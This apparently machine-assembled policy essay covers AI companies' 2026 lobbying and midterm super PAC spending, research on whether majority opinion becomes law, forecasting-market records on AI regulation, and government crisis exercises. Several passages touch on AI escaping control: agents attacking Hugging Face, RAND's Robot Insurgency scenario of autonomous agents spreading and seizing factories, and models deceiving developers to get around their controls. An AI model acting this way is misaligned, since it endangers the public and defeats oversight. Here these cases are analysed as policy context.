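The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) found $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI in the filings, which add up to $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Both totals are small for companies worth roughly a trillion dollars or more.

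Counts of AI lobbyists can overstate how much lobbying concerns frontier models. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that 774 organisations had lobbyists working on AI in 2025. These counts include hospitals, banks and weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, most of which have little interest in rules for training frontier models.

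Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political committees and to groups that don't reveal their donors. Most of the money went to two rival networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

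Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First wants stricter rules, and its affiliate raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), though its chief executive gave $1 million of his own to the network.

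| Network | Reported spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided when Bloomberg counted |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

The table uses Bloomberg's count in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it.

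The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the race, the most expensive contest of the year, even though his side spent more. The industry also showed state legislators that if they write an AI safety law, they might face heavy spending against them and lose their next election.

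Its victory came with setbacks. OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and both networks largely stayed out of competitive races in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

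The results are even weaker evidence of voters' views on regulation, because the advertisements rarely mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an advertisement that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found the same pattern in both parties' primaries.

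Of the two networks, the one that favours regulation spent more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about the networks when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He is closer to the truth about donations as a whole. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, though he had many reasons besides AI.

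Disclosed spending also doesn't include the value of personal access. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly got Trump to call off the signing of his May order overnight. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's own super PAC. Nobody can show what they got in return, if anything, but few supporters of regulation could give as much.

### Asking for rules and opposing bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. That summer, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* noted that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should make such rules.

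A company can sincerely support federal AI rules while opposing state ones. Fifty state laws might be worse than one federal law, and a bad bill can be worse than none. But as long as Congress passes nothing, a company that supports only federal rules in practice opposes every rule that has a chance of taking effect. The conflict is clearer with Leading the Future, which says it supports common-sense regulation while its affiliated nonprofit has opposed state rules and urged Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*.

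Anthropic asks for stricter rules than OpenAI does, but it spent more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, about $5.6 million to OpenAI's $3.8 million. These totals add the third-quarter filings to first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic has also lobbied to soften safety bills. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to remove from SB 1047 the power to punish developers before any harm occurred, and it judged the bill's benefits likely to outweigh its costs only after he had amended it. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed but usually not its position on them, so the totals can't show how much money went towards stopping regulation.

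### Does majority opinion become law?

The best-known attempt to measure how public opinion and interest groups affect US policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43% of the time. Changes that organised interests strongly opposed happened about 16% of the time, compared with about 47% for changes they strongly supported. Once Gilens and Page took account of what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference.

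Branham, Soroka and Wlezien dispute that last finding in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Using the same data, they found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. Gilens and Page would answer that ordinary people then get what they want mainly when richer people want it too. The data can't fully settle this, because it is hard to separate the influence of two groups that agree this often.

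Researchers disagree less about the finding that policy is hard to change. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues tracked 98 policy issues in Washington. The side with more money won only slightly more often, but whoever defended existing policy had a large advantage. There is no binding federal law on frontier AI, so opponents of regulation only need to prevent agreement on one.

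Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay in several countries, found that business usually won while voters weren't paying attention and often lost once they were. By that account, data-centre companies are likely to lose more often now that voters are paying attention to them, but the industry could still get the definition it wants in a frontier safety bill, where few voters would notice it.

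AI differs from many of these issues because the organised interests are divided. If 43% is roughly the right starting point for a popular proposal, a federal law is quite possible but less likely than not. The four years that Gilens and Page allowed would also be a long wait for a rule on frontier models.

### What the new Congress can do without Trump

From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which neither the Senate's 60-vote rule nor a veto can stop. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Democrats would issue many of them. OpenAI could leave a single congressman's important questions unanswered, but a company that defies a committee's subpoena risks prosecution or a court order. A committee could demand the records of the alerts that OpenAI received in June and July before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

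Trump's allies have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws through Congress, and the majority in either chamber can now also block such bills. If they do, states under new Democratic control will have more freedom to legislate, though the Justice Department can still challenge their laws in court.

Congress needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to require a developer to test a model or stop training one. Democrats haven't settled who would write such a bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A new AI safety caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to help write bills, but it has no formal power. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" because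 the public is more engaged than it was a year ago.

Polls can't show how long that engagement would last if people faced a real trade-off. In their headline questions, pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, not whether people would give up a model they use at work, as Fable's customers had to for 18 days in June. Polls also can't show what will happen if AI becomes a partisan issue. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If Democrats make regulation their own cause, Republican voters may turn against it, and Republican senators would have less reason to provide the votes any bill needs.

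## Forecasts and crisis exercises

Unlike most people who write about AI policy, Barnett gave probabilities for his optimistic forecast. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, he put the chance of sensible US requirements before 2035 at 60 to 90%, or 75 to 94% if AI transforms the economy before then. Such requirements could include testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights, or checking its answers with a second model that acts as a lie detector. The forecast was partly a reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and had told Barnett that he didn't expect governments to adopt any test that could catch a model hiding its real aims.

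His deadline is still eight years away. The nearest thing to such a rule is a clause in California's SB 53. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell the state. But the law doesn't require anyone to look for deception with methods like Barnett's.

Barnett also predicted that rules would become stricter as AI improved. One commenter warned that the trend might stall or reverse. Federal policy reversed within fifteen months, while Europe and three American states went in the direction Barnett expected. The same commenter offered a prediction about how many Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. Barnett declined to bet on it because strict rules could exist without much public concern. The two never agreed on an event that would show which of them was right.

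### Predictions that have come due

Forecasting websites set the exact terms of each question in advance. Metaculus combines its volunteers' estimates, and Manifold is a market where people bet play money. One way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

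Few questions about frontier regulation have resolved, and some of the best scores came from easy ones. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about a binding AI law before 2026. The crowd's last estimate was 1%, made when the year was nearly over. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) posted *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* on Metaculus in October 2023, before negotiators had agreed on those rules. The final estimate was 99%, and the question resolved in July 2024, after the EU had adopted the law. Schoenegger (2021) asked *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, and the crowd's answer was nine days late.

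Earlier forecasts are more informative. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* asked whether developers would still have to report to the government at the end of 2025. The forecast stood at 29% in late January, a week after Trump had revoked Biden's order. Users may have hoped that the Commerce Department would still finish its own reporting rule. Two weeks before the deadline, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 34% chance that a federal law requiring safety evaluations or licences would be in force by the end of 2025. Only a handful of people had bet, and their prices implied, impossibly, that such a law was more likely to be in force by January 2029 than by January 2030.

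| Prediction | When forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act will regulate foundation models (Beck and colleagues) | Final estimate, 2024 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 | None to speak of |
| Date the EU passes the AI Act (Schoenegger) | Final estimate, 2024 | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | Not applicable | Slightly too gloomy |
| US reporting rules survive 2025 (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 29% | No | 0.08 | Too hopeful |
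| The same question (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 15% | No | 0.02 | Slightly too hopeful |
| Binding US AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Final estimate, 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | None to speak of |
| US safety law in force before 2026 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 34% | No | 0.12 | Too hopeful |
| Formal EU enforcement against a leading developer by the end of 2026 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 63% | Apparently yes, August 2026 | 0.14 | Too gloomy |

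The wrong forecasts about the United States were all too hopeful, and those about Europe were too gloomy. An early commenter on Barnett's essay thought that many people who worry about AI are libertarians and therefore underestimate governments. The forecasts about the United States don't fit that explanation, though seven forecasts from partly overlapping groups of forecasters can't settle it.

The last row also shows how much a market's result depends on the question's wording. The Manifold market counted a formal request for information as an enforcement action, so the AI Office's August letters apparently qualified. Someone who saw only the result might think that the EU had punished a developer.

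Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, a market on the possible closure of the government's testing institute, had a different problem. One trader asked what would happen if officials renamed the institute or moved its work. After it later got a new name and new leaders, another trader argued that it had ceased to exist, though its testing continued.

### What forecasters expect next

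In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a US law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A thinly traded Manifold market implied a 69% chance, by almost the same date, of an event that was harder to bring about. The Metaculus forecast deserves more weight, but it is probably out of date because it predates Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the midterms. Trump could also meet its conditions alone by making his June testing scheme mandatory.

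Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* stood at 37% in early January and, according to a later copy of the page, at 26% on 9 May. As of early December, no new law or order seems to qualify. The most forceful American intervention of the year was the Commerce Department's controls on access to Fable. The question lists controls on access to a model among its possible safety requirements, but it covers only statutes and executive orders, and the department acted by letter. A forecaster could therefore have been right to say no without anticipating the intervention.

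Traders also became more doubtful that Congress would override state laws. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026. Another Manifold market, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law before January 3, 2027?*, suggests that traders thought Congress would find it easier to restrict faked media than large models. In October 2025 they gave 43% to restrictions on faked audio and images of real people, and 13% to restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computation.

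Forecasting sites seem to have very few questions about a government-ordered halt. The closest is Manifold's *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform*, which is about promises to pause or nationalise AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It stood at 16% in April 2025. That is weak evidence about whether a halt will happen, because the candidate could lose, and a president could order a halt without having campaigned on it.

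### What officials say they would support

Surveying officials is another way to predict what governments will do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became famous. A majority of the officials supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

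The Republican shift mildly supports Barnett, since it followed a visible jump in capability. But county and city officials don't regulate frontier models, and an official who favours oversight in a survey hasn't had to choose between two versions of a bill.

National legislators seldom answer academic surveys, so most evidence of their views comes from statements they sign. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call from the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They were a small minority of the two Houses, and campaigners had approached them. A year later the government still had no bill, which suggests that ministers' views matter much more in Britain than the number of sympathetic members.

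### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Crisis exercises require participants to make decisions. RAND, a research organisation that has run war games since the early Cold War, has the largest published series on AI. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios over about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

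*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which the researchers ran from spring 2025. They counted 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only one of the four groups was made up entirely of government people.

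The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, investigators confirmed that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread around the world and were taking over factories, but nobody knew the agents' goals.

In every session, the players' first concern was who was behind the attack, because the answers called for opposite responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to be ready to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had acted alone, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The players saw that doing both would be very hard.

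The players' responses mixed rivalry with caution. Fear of another attack also pushed them towards more aggressive action before they knew who the attacker was. This is worrying because a government that misidentified the attacker in the first week could lose a partner it needed in the second. The culprit in the real Hugging Face incident was also unknown for four days after the company announced the attack, but nobody had died, so the President was not under pressure to retaliate.

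The players looked for steps that made sense no matter who was to blame, such as protecting military communications and cutting off data centres that might be compromised. They also asked which machines the government could switch off without shutting down everything. Many thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond, and that it might be nearly impossible to stop agents that had spread so far.

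Smith and colleagues drew three priorities from the sessions: the ability to analyse an AI model quickly, infrastructure that keeps working during an attack, and a response plan written beforehand. Players noted that analysing a model quickly might require help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. These measures would help a government cope with escaped agents but would not stop a company from building them.

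### Pandemics, cabinets and races

RAND has used the same format for a biological disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI and causes a pandemic. This is closer than the Robot Insurgency scenario to the engineered outbreak that worries many supporters of regulation, and the exercise had more than twice as many players.

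*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, helped develop them. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played a cabinet facing criminals who were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had backed FlowGPT, so restricting it would damage the government's own project. Any European government that hopes to have a national AI champion could realistically face the same difficulty.

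In Canada, the office that serves the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). The resulting CIGI report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. The exercise suggests that officials in at least some capitals take these risks seriously enough to spend a day discussing them, but it does not commit any government to pass a law.

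Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers began developing in 2018, starts its scenario much earlier. Teams play states such as the United States and China, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, as they compete to build transformative AI over several years. The organisers ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 and found that teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and that the theft of AI technology often mattered a great deal.

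TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a crisis exercise in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players intervened quickly and forcefully, but they did so to get ahead of a rival. Real American chip policy has been less consistent, partly because Nvidia lobbies presidents.

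AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 about a race to superintelligence, also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises that its team ran while preparing it. The scenario describes where its writers think events are heading, so readers can't learn from it how often players chose to slow down.

### What the games leave out

RAND's exercises begin after prevention has failed, because Smith and colleagues think American policy is more likely to develop through crises than through action in advance. This is the exercises' most serious limit as evidence on whether governments will step in. They can show what officials would want on the first day of a disaster, but not whether those officials would have accepted the downsides of preventing it.

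The players also know they are in a game about dangerous AI, whereas a real official hearing of strange failures in the power grid might first suspect a software update. RAND partly addressed this by hiding the culprit at the start, but in the second half the players received a confirmed answer, which real governments may never get.

RAND chose many of its players because they had worked on AI or shown interest in it. Ministers who have never thought about the subject might be slower to act, or easier to frighten. Players in a two-hour game also don't have to face donors, courts or angry customers, and ordering a data centre to shut down has no real consequences.

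The people who design a game also decide what each move leads to. The moderator in Paris may have been right that a chip embargo would endanger Taiwan, but the game couldn't test that, because he set the odds. Designers who assume that races end badly will usually produce games in which they do. RAND's funders include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long supported work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says donors don't influence its findings, though their money may affect which crises people rehearse.

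### Whether rehearsal helps

Even an accurate exercise can have little effect. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country was not ready for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised the government for failing to act on enough of the lessons of its exercises. American officials spent much of 2019 on Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which travellers bring a respiratory virus from China. They found confusion over which agency was in charge, but had only a few months to fix it before Covid-19 arrived.

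South Korea got more from a much smaller rehearsal. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen experts worked through a scenario in which a family falls ill with an unknown pneumonia after a trip to China. They developed a way to test for the cause, which gave health officials a starting point when Covid-19 reached the country the following month.
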